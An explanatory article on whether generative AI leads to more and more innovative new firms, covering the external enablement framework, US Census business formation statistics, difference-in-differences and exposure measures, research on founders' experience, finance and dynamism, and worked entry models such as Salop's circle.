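# Generative AI and the founding of new firms

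## What generative AI offers a founder, and how new firms are counted

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content on request. Large language models, which work mainly with text and code, came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Founders use these systems to write software, draft documents, study markets and get advice, all of which they once had to pay for or learn to do themselves. Economists and management scholars have since asked whether this leads to more new firms, and in particular more firms with new products or methods. This is hard to measure, partly because someone who files for a business tax number may never open a business, and a business that does open may sell the same things as those nearby.

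### From an idea to a first sale

D'Angelo, Cavallo and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and new venture creation*, studied a young firm they call Alpha. Its two founders came from corporate storytelling and brand communication, and they were developing a digital platform that writes résumés, motivation letters and social media posts to suit a job seeker's personality. They used large language models extensively in the early phases, but still hired outside advisers, who helped them keep up with changes in AI. The advisers worked under ordinary supplier contracts and received no shares. The study draws on interviews with six people at one firm, so it can illustrate how founders work with AI but cannot show whether Alpha would have existed without it.

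If one of these founders had started alone, they would have had at least six jobs to do between the idea and the first sale. As of late 2026, AI systems can do a large part of each.

| Job | What current AI systems can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Market research | Find and summarise competitors, draft interview questions, analyse customer comments | Establish that strangers will pay |
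| Prototype | Write and test most of the code for a software product | Build a physical device and try it out in use |
| Website | Produce the text, images and code, and put the site online | Take on the hosting contract as a legal party |
| Contracts | Draft terms, explain clauses, point out unusual ones | Sign, or carry a lawyer's liability for the advice |
| Marketing | Write advertisements and answer routine enquiries | Supply a reputation or personal contacts |
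| Bookkeeping | Sort transactions, prepare invoices and draft accounts | Answer to the tax authority for errors |

Most entries in the last column concern law and other people, and better models will not remove them. An AI system cannot own a firm or owe tax. Since May 2019, the US form for a business tax number has required the social security number or individual taxpayer number of a responsible party, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, December 2025* (2026). The table also somewhat overstates how much the technology helps founders in general, because Alpha sells software. Someone who opens a bakery gets the same help with the website and the accounts, but still needs premises, an oven and someone who can bake.

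### Generative AI as an external enabler

Earlier technologies shortened the same list of jobs. *New Technologies, Vegans, Disasters, and All That Stuff* (Davidsson, 2023) gives cloud computing, crowdfunding platforms and rapid prototyping as examples of external enablers. These are significant changes outside the founder's control, such as a new technology, a new law or a demographic shift, that make some new ventures possible or easier. *External enablement of new venture creation* (Davidsson, Recker and von Briel, 2018) built a framework on this idea as an alternative to "entrepreneurial opportunities". The framework is practical because researchers can date the release of a technology, whereas an opportunity is hard to observe until someone has succeeded with it.

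The framework assumes that every change it covers benefits some organisations, and that quite different changes can bring similar benefits. Davidsson, Recker and von Briel (2025) set out these two basic assumptions in their update of the framework, *External Enablement of Entrepreneurial Actions and Outcomes*. By 2025 scholars were applying it to established organisations as well as startups. This matters for generative AI because an established firm can buy the same subscription as a founder.

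Davidsson and Sufyan (2023), in *What does AI think of AI as an external enabler*, made an early attempt to apply the framework to AI. They interviewed ChatGPT 4.0 as if it were an expert, in four rounds, and analysed 175 pages of transcript. ChatGPT misread several of the framework's concepts at first, and the researchers corrected it with further prompts, so its later agreement with the framework is partly a result of their coaching. Davidsson is also one of the framework's originators, as the paper declares. The paper contains no data on what founders did, so it is best read as a careful list of possibilities.

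The framework starts with the enabler, which has a scope and an onset. Scope covers the places, industries, population groups and span of time in which the enabler can help new ventures. According to ChatGPT's answers, AI has a broad scope on all four counts, but it helps less in crafts and personal services and more among people who are young, urban and at ease with technology. Davidsson and Sufyan add a distinction, left implicit in the original framework, between the industries AI strongly affects and the industries founders come from. These may differ because outsiders may see the opening first.

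Onset means how gradually and how predictably the change arrives. In its interview with two researchers, ChatGPT described AI's onset as gradual and somewhat predictable. The researchers considered this an industry insider's view and argued that AI became relevant to most people rather suddenly, between late 2022 and early 2023. Much of the later statistical work depends on their being right, because a sudden and widely unexpected release lets researchers compare the months before it with the months after.

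An enabler helps a venture through what the framework calls mechanisms. An earlier paper, von Briel, Davidsson and Recker (2018), in *Digital Technologies as External Enablers of New Venture Creation*, had named six for digital technologies in the computer hardware sector. The later list is longer, and ChatGPT's answers picked out five of its entries as the likeliest for AI:

- Compression saves time: a prototype takes a weekend where it used to take a quarter.
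- Conservation saves money or other resources, such as the fee for a first website.
- Resource access opens up something that already existed but was out of reach, for instance advanced computing rented by the hour.
- Generation allows a new or improved product.
- Enclosing helps the venture keep more of the value it creates, for example through more loyal customers.

ChatGPT rated other mechanisms, including greater legitimacy, lower uncertainty and higher demand, as less likely to be widespread, mostly on the grounds that AI causes them indirectly. For example, AI may raise demand by improving a product, but the direct mechanism is then generation.

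Mechanisms also differ in how hard they are to notice (opacity) and how much effort it takes to use them (agency-intensity). Agency-intensity applies well to AI, since a founder needs little effort or expertise to use a ready-made tool but needs data, specialists and capital to train a custom model. ChatGPT's treatment of opacity is less convincing. Its answers contrasted simple decision trees with deep neural networks, which are hard to interpret. But a founder can notice at once that a neural network saves her a day of drafting, even if nobody understands its calculations well.

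The framework also gives an enabler three possible roles in a venture, and it may play several at once. It can trigger a venture, as when a marketing employee who cannot program decides to start a software firm, or trigger a change of direction in an existing firm. It can shape the venture, its product or the process of building it, as when a firm begins with two people instead of the six it would once have needed. And it can enhance outcomes such as funding, growth or profit. Triggering would show up in the number of new firms, shaping in their size and organisation, and enhancement in their survival and growth. Davidsson and Sufyan also raise the possibility that an enabler triggers more ventures, or fewer, than its effect on outcomes would justify, a question they thought was beyond a system like ChatGPT. If AI makes starting a firm look easy but succeeding proves harder, the number of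 new firms could rise without any increase in the number of good ones.

### Cheaper work, new products and the research so far

*GenAI in Entrepreneurship* (Kusetogullari, Kusetogullari and colleagues, 2025) draws a simpler distinction, between "doing current work more effectively" and "doing new things". Compression and conservation belong to the first category, and generation belongs to the second. The distinction matters for innovation because cheaper bookkeeping and websites could increase the number of cafés and consultancies without bringing any new product to market. A venture can do both. Researchers call a startup AI-enabled when it uses generative AI in its internal work, and AI-native when its product or service depends on the technology. Alpha was clearly AI-enabled, and a platform that writes text to order is also close to AI-native.

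The same paper systematically reviews the academic literature, based on a search of two databases for English-language journal articles published up to 6 March 2025. The search returned 688 records, and 83 remained after filtering by type and subject, removing duplicates and reading abstracts. A clustering algorithm then grouped the articles by keyword into five themes: business models and market trends (21 articles), sustainable innovation and strategy (20), data-driven technology trends (18), education (13), and digital transformation and behaviour (11). The field is young, with 47 of the 83 articles dating from 2024.

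The number 83 probably overstates how much scholars knew about founders who use generative AI. The search terms included "chatbot" and older language-processing techniques, and the final set includes articles on 5G networks and on predicting cryptocurrency prices. Several of the behavioural studies are surveys of students, including one of 604 respondents at Vietnamese universities, and they measure the intention to start a digital business, which is even further from an operating firm than a tax filing is. Kusetogullari and colleagues call for more "macro-level" research on how generative AI changes the conditions for entrepreneurship and business dynamics, meaning the rates at which firms are born, grow, shrink and close. They also call for work on regulation that guards against misuse while leaving room for experiment. More recently, Lu, Zhao and Zheng (2026) organised another review,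 *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship*, around an "Empowerment-Entrapment Framework", whose name refers to both the benefits and the hazards of the technology.

### How the United States counts new firms

Research on whole economies needs a count of entry, the start of new firms in a market, and each available count measures something slightly different. The most timely one for the United States is the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics*. Founders who want to hire staff, and often those who only want to set up a company, apply to the tax authority for an employer identification number, and the Bureau counts these applications every month. Its series go back to July 2004. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026) gives the following seasonally adjusted figures, which show the relative size of the series.

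| Series | What it counts | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Business applications | Requests for an employer number, without estates, trusts and some other categories | 496,443 |
| High-propensity applications | Applications with features that often lead to a payroll: a corporate form, a plan to hire, a first wage date, or an industry such as restaurants | 145,918 |
| Applications with planned wages | High-propensity applications that state a date for the first wages | 38,235 |
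| Applications from corporations | High-propensity applications whose legal form is a corporation | 41,552 |
| Projected formations, four quarters | Employer firms that the Bureau expects from that month's applications within a year | 28,994 |
| Projected formations, eight quarters | The same, within two years | 39,399 |

The table's rows overlap, so they cannot be added together. Planned-wage and corporate applications both fall within the high-propensity group, and one application can be both. The top and bottom of the table show that the Bureau expects about 6 in every 100 applications to lead to an employer firm, one with at least one paid employee, within a year, and about 8 in 100 within two. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) gives a similar one-year proportion for September 2026, with 534,947 applications and 29,022 projected formations within four quarters.

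The Bureau uses the answers on each application to estimate its probability of turning into an employer firm, then adds up the probabilities to get a projection. If 200 of 1,000 applications have a probability of 0.20 and the other 800 have a probability of 0.02, the expected number of employer firms is 200 × 0.20 + 800 × 0.02 = 56. Adding many low-probability applications therefore raises the projection only a little.

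The method is weak for studying AI's effects because the Bureau has to estimate the probabilities from applicants whose later history it already knows. In the February 2026 release, actual formations within four quarters were available only for applications up to December 2022, one month after ChatGPT appeared. Every later figure in that series was a projection. A model fitted to earlier applicants will predict too many employer firms if generative AI lets founders put off their first hire, and too few if it helps more applicants go on to hire employees.

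A change of definition complicates comparisons over time. When the U.S. Census Bureau published the January 2026 data on 11 February, it removed internet-sales applications from the high-propensity and corporate series, but not from the total, and revised both series back to their beginning. It had noticed a spike in applications from corporations that planned to sell online, and found that such applicants had seldom become employers. Under the old definition, the Bureau reported 62,750 corporate applications and 154,338 high-propensity ones in December 2025. The February figures in the table are about a third lower for corporations and about 5 per cent lower for the high-propensity group, although total applications hardly differed. The comparison is rough because the months are different, an outage closed the online application system at the end of December, and the Bureau changed its industry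 codes in the same update. Still, anyone who plots corporate applications from an old download will see growth that the current series no longer contains.

The Bureau recognises a formation by a firm's first payroll tax liability, so a founder who earns a living with AI tools and hires nobody appears in its data only as an application. One might expect a labour-saving technology to produce such nonemployer firms. The Business Dynamics Statistics, a second official source, also leaves them out. It counts new employer firms once a year, from employment in the pay period that includes 12 March. None of these series records whether a firm sells anything new, so researchers have to use other evidence for that, such as product launches, patents or venture capital.

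### Comparing more and less affected groups

A rise in business applications after November 2022 would not by itself show that AI played a part, because interest rates, layoffs and working habits were changing too. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a more affected group with the change in a less affected one. For example, the more affected group could be industries where generative AI can do much of the work, and the less affected group industries where it can do little.

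| New firms per quarter | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More affected industries | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Less affected industries | 80 | 92 | +12 |

The estimate is (130 − 100) − (92 − 80) = 18 additional firms per quarter. Researchers use the increase of 12 in the less affected industries to estimate what would have happened anyway, and attribute the remaining 18 to AI. The result depends on whether they compare changes in the number of firms or percentage changes. The less affected industries grew by 15 per cent. If the others had grown at the same rate, they would have reached 115, so the estimate would be 15 additional firms instead of 18.

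The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. Researchers usually check whether they did so in the years before the release. This helps, but it cannot rule out another shock that hit only the more affected group at the same time, such as a wave of layoffs among programmers. The method also measures only a relative effect. If AI added ten firms per quarter to both groups, the subtraction would remove all ten. And if some founders switched from the less affected industries to the more affected ones, the estimate would count each of them twice, because the more affected group would gain a firm and the less affected group would lose one.

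*AI as "Co-founder"* (2026) treats the release of ChatGPT as a worldwide shock to the cost of starting a firm and compares small areas of China that differed beforehand in how many people had AI-specific skills. It counts new firms by company registrations. A registration is closer to a legal firm than a US tax-number application is, but it doesn't show whether the company trades.

Other studies sort industries or workers by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of their work generative AI can do or assist with. People or language models score each task in an occupational database, for example by whether AI could greatly shorten the time it takes. Suppose bookkeepers spend half their time recording transactions (score 1), 30 per cent settling disputed items with clients (0.5) and 20 per cent visiting clients' premises (0). Weighting each score by time gives the occupation an exposure of 0.5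 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. An industry's exposure is the average across its occupations, weighted by their shares of staff. If the staff in accounting services are 60 per cent bookkeepers and 40 per cent managers, and managers have an exposure of 0.45, the industry scores 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.57.

An exposure score of this kind describes what AI could do, and actual use may lag well behind it. The score also does not distinguish a task that AI takes over from one that it helps a person do better. Scores become outdated because raters judge the AI systems they know, and later systems can do more. The staffing figures describe established firms, and a new firm may divide up its work quite differently. It is also unclear whether a founder's exposure should be measured by their old occupation or their new firm's industry. A nurse who founds a software company leaves an occupation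 with a fairly low score and enters an industry with a high one, so a study that sorts people by their old jobs and a study that sorts firms by their industry will put her in opposite groups.

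## What drives innovative entrepreneurship

Economists studied what leads people to found innovative firms long before generative AI. Their findings help to predict the technology's effects, because a new tool leads more people to found such firms only if it eases something that was holding founders back. Many founders do not want to innovate. *The Role of Entrepreneurship in US Job Creation and Economic Dynamism* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes "subsistence" entrepreneurs, who create work for themselves and perhaps a few relatives, from "transformational" ones, who intend to innovate and grow.

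### How much depends on a few young firms

Between 1980 and 2010, new US employer firms created an average of 2.9 million jobs a year, while the private sector as a whole gained about 1.4 million. Decker and colleagues consider it misleading to conclude from this that startups produce all net job growth, partly because that ignores what happens to the startups afterwards. If the startups founded in one year begin with 100 jobs between them, closures have typically destroyed about 50 jobs by the fifth year, but the surviving firms have added 30, so the group still employs about 80 people.

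A small number of surviving firms add most of these jobs. The median surviving young firm hardly grows. Firms that expand their staff by more than 25 per cent a year make up about 15 per cent of all US firms and create about half of all new jobs, before subtracting the jobs that other firms cut. Many of these fast-growing firms are young. Startups in their first year make up less than 10 per cent of firms and create about another 20 per cent of new jobs.

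There is less evidence on productivity. One study of manufacturing that Decker and colleagues cite attributes 35 per cent of productivity growth to new plants replacing those that close. In retail, most productivity growth comes from new shops replacing old ones, but many of the new shops are branches of existing chains, which is not entrepreneurship in the usual sense. Researchers have studied other services much less, although these include many of the businesses in which generative AI is most useful.

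### What founders know before they start

The founders of the fastest-growing firms are usually middle-aged. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, a 2020 paper by Pierre Azoulay, Benjamin Jones, J. Daniel Kim and Javier Miranda, links US administrative records on firms, workers and owners. Founders who later hired at least one employee were about 42 on average when they started. Among the fastest-growing 1 in 1,000 new firms, the average was 45. Founders who had already worked in their firm's industry also succeeded much more often, which suggests that age matters largely because older people have had more time to learn a trade and meet its customers.

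*Pre-entry experience and the heterogeneity in startup performance* (Bahoo-Torodi, Fontana and Malerba, 2026) provides a more detailed test from the AI industry itself. It follows 1,255 US AI startups founded between 1980 and 2014, well before ChatGPT, until the end of 2020. The researchers found most of the firms in Crunchbase, a commercial database of startups, and added others from patents and the proceedings of an AI conference. They then looked up the founders' careers. The percentages below come from their counts.

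| Founders' previous work | Startups | Failed | Acquired or went public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI firms | 107 | 5 (4.7%) | 15 (14.0%) |
| Universities | 290 | 23 (7.9%) | 58 (20.0%) |
| Supplier industries, such as chips and software | 311 | 19 (6.1%) | 68 (21.9%) |
| User industries, such as retail and health care | 386 | 33 (8.5%) | 61 (15.8%) |
| Unrelated work or unemployment | 161 | 24 (14.9%) | 7 (4.3%) |

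Economists call a firm a spinout if its founders come from an established organisation that has no formal tie to the new one. After adjusting for team size, funding, patents and other differences, Bahoo-Torodi and colleagues estimate that the risk of failure was 71 per cent lower for spinouts from AI firms, and 54 per cent lower for spinouts from supplier industries, than for startups whose founders had no related experience. All the groups with related experience were also several times as likely to be sold or listed on a stock market. Founders from suppliers knew the components and had seen how customers built them into products, whereas academics often lacked commercial skills.

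The failure counts are almost certainly too low. Crunchbase listed only 3 per cent of the startups as closed, and the researchers raised this to 8.3 per cent by checking another database and looking for dead websites, but a firm can keep its website running for years after its last sale. Founders were also not randomly assigned to their earlier jobs, so some of the advantage may reflect the ability of the people AI firms and chip makers hire rather than the experience they gain there. Still, nearly nine in ten of these startups had founders with related experience, so outsiders were rare in this industry regardless of how well they did.

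Some of the relevant experience comes in childhood. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked patent records to tax returns for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. In a sample of New York City pupils, mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between high- and low-income children.

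Bell and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to exposure, meaning contact with inventors through family or neighbours. Among adults living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those from Minneapolis, which has many medical device makers, in medical devices. The pattern holds within very narrow fields. Children of parents with a patent in amplifiers are much more likely to patent in amplifiers than in antennas. Girls are influenced by the women inventors around them rather than the men. The researchers consider the effect causal because inherited ability is unlikely to be so specific. However, the study counts anyone with a patent as an inventor, and many inventors spend their careers as employees.

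Both studies are also relevant to knowledge spillovers, where one organisation benefits from knowledge another paid to develop. Employees who leave to found a firm take technical and commercial knowledge with them, and this is easiest where many firms in an industry are close together. The benefit of such clusters is usually hard to measure because ambitious people move to them. Bell and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing adults who now live in the same city but grew up in different places, which they did not choose as children.

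### Money and the cost of failing

In their 2004 paper *Liquidity Constraints, Household Wealth, and Entrepreneurship*, Erik Hurst and Annamaria Lusardi used US survey data to show that the chance of starting a business hardly varied with wealth across most of the population, and rose only among the richest 5 per cent. This suggests that lack of money does not keep many people from founding firms. People who had received an inheritance were more likely to start a business, but so were people who would inherit later, so the extra cash may not explain the difference. However, household surveys include very few founders of ambitious technology firms, who may need far more capital than most founders.

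Bell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about inventors. At the colleges that produce the most inventors, such as MIT, students from poor and rich families go on to patent at fairly similar rates. If a lack of money kept poorer graduates from innovating, they should patent less than their richer classmates. But students from poor families who reach MIT have already overcome unusual obstacles, so the comparison may understate how much money matters to others.

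Founders also risk the income they give up. *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (Hombert, Schoar and colleagues, 2020) studies a French reform that reduced this risk for unemployed people. Before the reform took effect in 2001, an unemployed person who started a business lost any remaining benefits. Afterwards, the unemployment insurance agency made up the difference between the income from the business and the old benefit for up to three years. For example, someone entitled to €1,200 a month who earned €500 from the business would receive €700, and someone who earned €1,200 or more would receive nothing. The reform therefore helped people who were unsure whether they would succeed, since it gave nothing extra to those who were sure to succeed and little reason to start to those who were sure to fail.

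Economists disagree about whom such insurance attracts. In what Hombert and colleagues call the selection view, capable people would have started firms anyway, so easier entry brings in weaker founders. In the experimentation view, many capable people stay out because they dislike risk, and insurance lets them find out whether they are good at business.

To tell these views apart, the researchers used a form of difference-in-differences. They ranked industries by the share of sole proprietors among new firms before the reform, because unemployed founders tend to start sole proprietorships. Registrations grew by 14 percentage points more in the most affected quarter of industries than in the least affected. The additional firms started smaller, but they survived, hired and grew about as well as earlier ones, and their founders were no less educated. These results support the experimentation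 view.

Total employment rose only slightly, because the new firms' jobs displaced jobs at small established competitors almost one for one. Value added per worker was about €7,000 a year higher at the new firms than at the shrinking ones, so the economy probably still benefited. These figures do not measure innovation, since a newly registered firm in France may be a one-person plumbing business. The unemployed are also not typical of founders elsewhere.

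### Entry rules and customers

Government rules can also make starting a firm slower and more expensive. In *The Regulation of Entry* (2002), Simeon Djankov and three colleagues counted the procedures, days and fees that a new firm needed to operate legally in 85 countries. Countries with heavier rules had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but not better public or private goods. Such comparisons cannot show that the rules caused the corruption, since badly governed countries may have both. Hombert and colleagues add that comparisons between countries cannot show what kinds of people start firms when entry becomes easier. This is a serious gap if the aim is innovation, because faster registration helps a hairdresser as much as a biotechnology firm, which may still face years of safety approvals.

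Demand is the factor that founders control least. In a new industry, customers may not know what they want, because they have never used anything like the product. This may explain an odd result in the AI study. Bahoo-Torodi and colleagues attribute the survival advantage of founders from neighbouring industries to those who came from suppliers, although founders from user industries were the largest group and often sold their firms successfully. Earlier research on semiconductors, where customers knew their needs better, found that founders from user industries survived longer in products for particular markets. Knowledge of customers seems to help most once customers have settled habits. Until then, founders have to show people prototypes to see how they react.

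### When new firms innovate and when large ones do

Even a well-prepared founder may enter an industry in which large firms do most of the innovating. The economist Joseph Schumpeter described two patterns of innovation. In his early work, new firms introduce innovations and displace old ones, a pattern later scholars named Schumpeter Mark I. In his later work, large firms with research laboratories innovate repeatedly, a pattern named Schumpeter Mark II. An industry is Mark II if the same ten companies hold most of its patents for decades, and Mark I if its leading innovators keep changing and many are newcomers.

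Breschi, Malerba and Orsenigo (2000), in *Technological Regimes and Schumpeterian Patterns of Innovation*, explain the difference by four conditions:

- Technological opportunity is how much innovation a given research effort is likely to yield. Rich opportunities attract newcomers, but they also reward large laboratories, so this condition alone does not decide the matter.
- Appropriability is how well an innovator can keep others from copying. Strong protection helps a successful firm stay ahead, while weak protection lets others catch up.
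- Cumulativeness is how much today's innovation depends on yesterday's. If each advance builds on a firm's own earlier work, newcomers start far behind.
- The knowledge base may be simple or complex, and specialised or general. Large firms have an advantage when a product requires many kinds of knowledge at once.

Breschi and colleagues related measures of these conditions to the concentration of innovation, the stability of firms' rankings and the importance of newcomers. The same industries tend to show the same pattern in different countries, according to *Schumpeterian patterns of innovation and the sources of breakthrough inventions*. This suggests that the technology matters more than national policy. Much of this research relies on patents, however, so it is less informative about fields such as software, where many innovators never apply for one.

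Startups often lead in an industry's first years, before anyone has much experience, and established firms may take over later. Researchers who study a new technology shortly after its release may therefore see new firms enter at a higher rate than will last.

### Productive and unproductive enterprise

An ambitious person might design a better pump, lobby for a tariff on imported pumps, or run a protection racket. Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, called these uses of talent productive, unproductive and destructive. He argued that societies differ less in how many enterprising people they have than in what they reward them for. In imperial China, for example, passing the civil service examinations brought more wealth and prestige than commerce did. If the "rules of the game" change, the same people will put their effort elsewhere.

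In *Testing Baumol*, Sobel (2008) compared US states and found that productive enterprise, measured by indicators such as patents and venture capital per head, was more common in states that scored better on an index of economic freedom. The result fits Baumol's argument, although prosperous states may attract investors and adopt market-friendly laws for the same underlying reasons. Many businesses are also hard to classify as productive or unproductive. A firm that files thousands of patent lawsuits might be defending inventors or extorting settlements, and a count of new firms would record it the same way in either case.

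### The decline in US dynamism before 2020

According to the Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, 564,000 firms started in the United States in 1977, making up 16.5 per cent of all firms. In 2006 there were almost as many startups, 557,000, but they made up only 10.8 per cent because the total number of firms had grown by about half. The share then fell to about 8 per cent in the recession that began in 2007. Business applications rose after 2020, and researchers must judge any effect of AI against the long decline that came before.

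Decker and colleagues calculated that the share of private-sector workers employed by firms up to about five years old also fell, from 18.9 per cent in the late 1980s to 13.4 per cent just before the recession. The move from manufacturing to services should have raised this share, because service firms open and close more often. Large chains were replacing independent shops, which explains some of the fall in retail trade. But *Declining Business Dynamism* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2016), a later review by the same researchers, describes a decline across industries, regions and firm sizes, so chain stores cannot be the main cause.

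*Demographic Origins of the Start-up Deficit* (Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin, 2024) attributes roughly half of the fall in the startup rate to slower growth in the supply of workers since the late 1970s. A made-up example illustrates the mechanism. Suppose existing firms employ the whole workforce of 100 people this year and, after closures and expansions, will employ 97 next year. If the workforce grows by 2 per cent, new firms must employ the other 5. If it grows by 1 per cent, they need only employ 4. New firms' employment is a fifth lower, although nothing has changed at the existing firms. This fits the finding that established firms' survival and average growth at each age have changed little. Karahan and colleagues also found support in comparisons between states, and in a rise in entry during the 1960s and 1970s, when the workforce was growing faster.

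In *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, Akcigit and Ates (2023) used a model of competition between leading firms and followers to compare several possible causes of rising market concentration and falling dynamism. They found that the most important was a slowdown in the spread of knowledge from leaders to followers. When followers learn less, they fall further behind and have less to gain from trying to catch up. Leaders then face less of a threat and can innovate less too. Akcigit and Ates also point out that patents have become more concentrated among the firms that already hold the most, especially since 2000. A summary of their work by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, adds that a large firm can buy a promising patent and leave it unused.

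These explanations could both be right, but the demographic one has more direct evidence because workforce growth is easy to measure and depends mostly on births decades earlier. The spread of knowledge can only be inferred from models or patents. But the startup rate in high-technology industries began to fall only after 2000, more than twenty years after workforce growth began to slow. Obstacles to learning from leading firms may therefore matter more for innovative firms than the national figures suggest.

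### Which of these factors generative AI could change

Early evidence from China suggests that generative AI may reduce founders' need for experience, money and staff. *AI as "Co-founder"* reports that after the release of ChatGPT, areas with more AI skills saw more first-time founders, fewer shareholders per new firm and smaller founding teams. Areas with many patents in other technologies did not see a comparable rise in new firms, so general inventiveness may not be enough to benefit from generative AI. The judgements below extend this reasoning to the other factors, most of which nobody has yet tested directly.

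| Factor | Plausible effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Industry experience | Ease, in part | AI systems can explain a trade and do some of its technical work, but they cannot supply contacts or a former employer's private knowledge |
| Early exposure to inventors | Unchanged | It works through people whom children know, and any effect on founders would take decades to appear |
| Finance and personal wealth | Ease for software and services | Founders need less paid help before the first sale, but factories and laboratories cost as much as before |
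| Insurance against failure | Unchanged | A founder may lose less money on a failed attempt, but AI does not replace a lost salary |
| Knowledge spillovers and clusters | Ease or tighten | Published knowledge reaches remote founders more easily, but places that already have AI skills may gain most |
| Entry regulation | Ease the paperwork only | AI can complete forms and explain rules, but the fees, licences and safety approvals remain |
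| Demand | Unchanged or tighten | Founders can show customers a prototype sooner, but so can their competitors, and customers have no more money to spend |
| Protection from copying | Tighten | Rivals, including large firms, can use the same tools to imitate a product |
| Cumulative advantage of large firms | Ease or tighten | Newcomers can rent advanced models, but established firms can combine them with their own data and customers |
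| Rewards for productive enterprise | Unchanged | AI lowers the cost of lobbying letters and dubious lawsuits as well as of useful products |
| Growth of the workforce | Unchanged | The number of people of working age depends on births and migration |

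## How cheaper tasks and cheaper tests change the decision to start a firm

Most people who could found a firm already have a job or could find one. In the simplest economic account, they start the firm if the expected profit, minus the cost of starting it, exceeds the wage they would give up. Robert Lucas built a well-known model around this choice in 1978. According to *Firm Size and Development* (Hopenhayn, 2016), people in Lucas's model differ in how well they could run a firm but are equally good as employees. The best managers therefore become founders, and everyone else works for a wage.

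Suppose a marketing manager is deciding whether to spend a year starting a business instead of earning her salary. The business has a 30 per cent chance of making $400,000 and otherwise makes nothing, so her expected profit is $120,000. The table adds the possible effects of generative AI one at a time.

| Situation | Expected profit | Start-up cost | Salary given up | Does she start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
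| Before AI | $120,000 | $40,000 | $90,000 | No, she is $10,000 short |
| AI halves the start-up cost | $120,000 | $20,000 | $90,000 | Yes, by $10,000 |
| Rivals enter too, and success pays only $350,000 | $105,000 | $20,000 | $90,000 | No, she is $5,000 short |
| AI does part of her old job, and her salary falls | $105,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 | Yes, by $5,000 |

AI could raise a potential founder's profit by making the business cheaper to run, or raise her salary by making her more productive as an employee. A rise in the number of new firms is therefore hard to interpret. *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) found that US business applications grew faster after 2022 in sectors more exposed to AI. Gallacher concluded that AI may have lowered the cost of entry, raised the returns to founding a firm, or both.

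If AI lowers people's wages or otherwise worsens their jobs, some might found firms because their alternatives are poorer. There is a little evidence on this. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, looked for this effect among employees of young US startups. After the release of ChatGPT, employees left the startups more exposed to AI at a higher rate, but they were only an estimated 1.5 per cent more likely to leave to found a firm, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, Marchesi and Tang, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, report that US workers in occupations suited to AI became more likely to move into self-employment.

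Both findings can be true. A copywriter who loses her job and takes freelance work is self-employed, but she may not describe herself as a founder on LinkedIn, where Gupta and colleagues got their career data. Neither finding shows whether the people who did move were escaping a worse job or pursuing a better business.

### Free entry and the number of rivals

The table assumed that profit falls when rivals enter. Steven Salop's 1979 model shows how large the fall might be. In the model, customers are evenly spaced around a circle, and each customer's position represents what they want, such as their preferred time for a fitness class. Firms are also evenly spaced around the circle. A customer who buys from a firm at distance d pays the price and also loses t × d in value, because the product does not quite match what they want.

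The circle is one unit long, with one unit of customers and N firms. A firm that charges p while its neighbours charge p′ sells 1/N + (p′ − p)/t. If it raises its price by a dollar, it earns a dollar more from each customer it keeps, but it loses 1/t customers and the margin (the price minus the unit cost) on each. The gain equals the loss when the margin is t times the quantity sold. When all firms charge the same price, each sells 1/N, so the margin is t/N and each firm's profit before the entry cost is t/N².

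Founders enter as long as this profit exceeds the entry cost, F. Entry stops when t/N² = F, which gives √(t/F) firms. If F falls by 36 per cent, the number of firms rises by 25 per cent (1/√0.64 = 1.25) and each firm's margin falls by 20 per cent. The next table applies this to a market with 10,000 customers and t = $4,000.

| | Entry cost $100,000 | Entry cost $64,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 20 | 25 |
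| Customers per firm | 500 | 400 |
| Margin per customer | $200 | $160 |
| Profit per firm before the entry cost | $100,000 | $64,000 |
| Average cost to a customer of an imperfect fit | $50 | $40 |

Founders end up no better off, because profit again just covers the cost of entry. Customers gain $50 each, $40 from lower prices and $10 from products that fit them better. Founders who enter early might do well for a time, but the model applies only after everyone has adjusted.

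The number of firms grows more slowly than the entry cost falls because every new rival takes away customers and also forces prices down. Several assumptions lie behind the exact figures:

- Every customer buys exactly once, so new firms only divide up existing customers. If lower prices or better-fitting products attracted new customers, more firms could survive.
- Customers' tastes stay as strong as before. If AI tools led firms to offer more similar products, customers would care less about which one they chose. A fall of 36 per cent in t would cancel the effect of cheaper entry, leaving 20 firms with a margin of $128.
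- All firms have the same costs. If AI makes every customer cheaper to serve, competition passes the whole saving on to customers, and the number of firms does not change.
- Established firms have no advantage and can adjust their products freely to make room for a newcomer. In practice they may have loyal customers, and a newcomer may find that the best positions on the circle are taken.

The basic model also assumes that a large firm serves each customer at the same cost as a small one. Gu and Wenzel (2026), in *Product differentiation, economies of scale and entry*, instead assume that a firm's unit cost falls as it sells more, as it may in manufacturing or food retail. Firms then cut prices more to win sales, so the market supports fewer of them. A 36 per cent fall in the entry cost still raises the number of firms by 25 per cent, but each firm sells less, so its unit cost rises.

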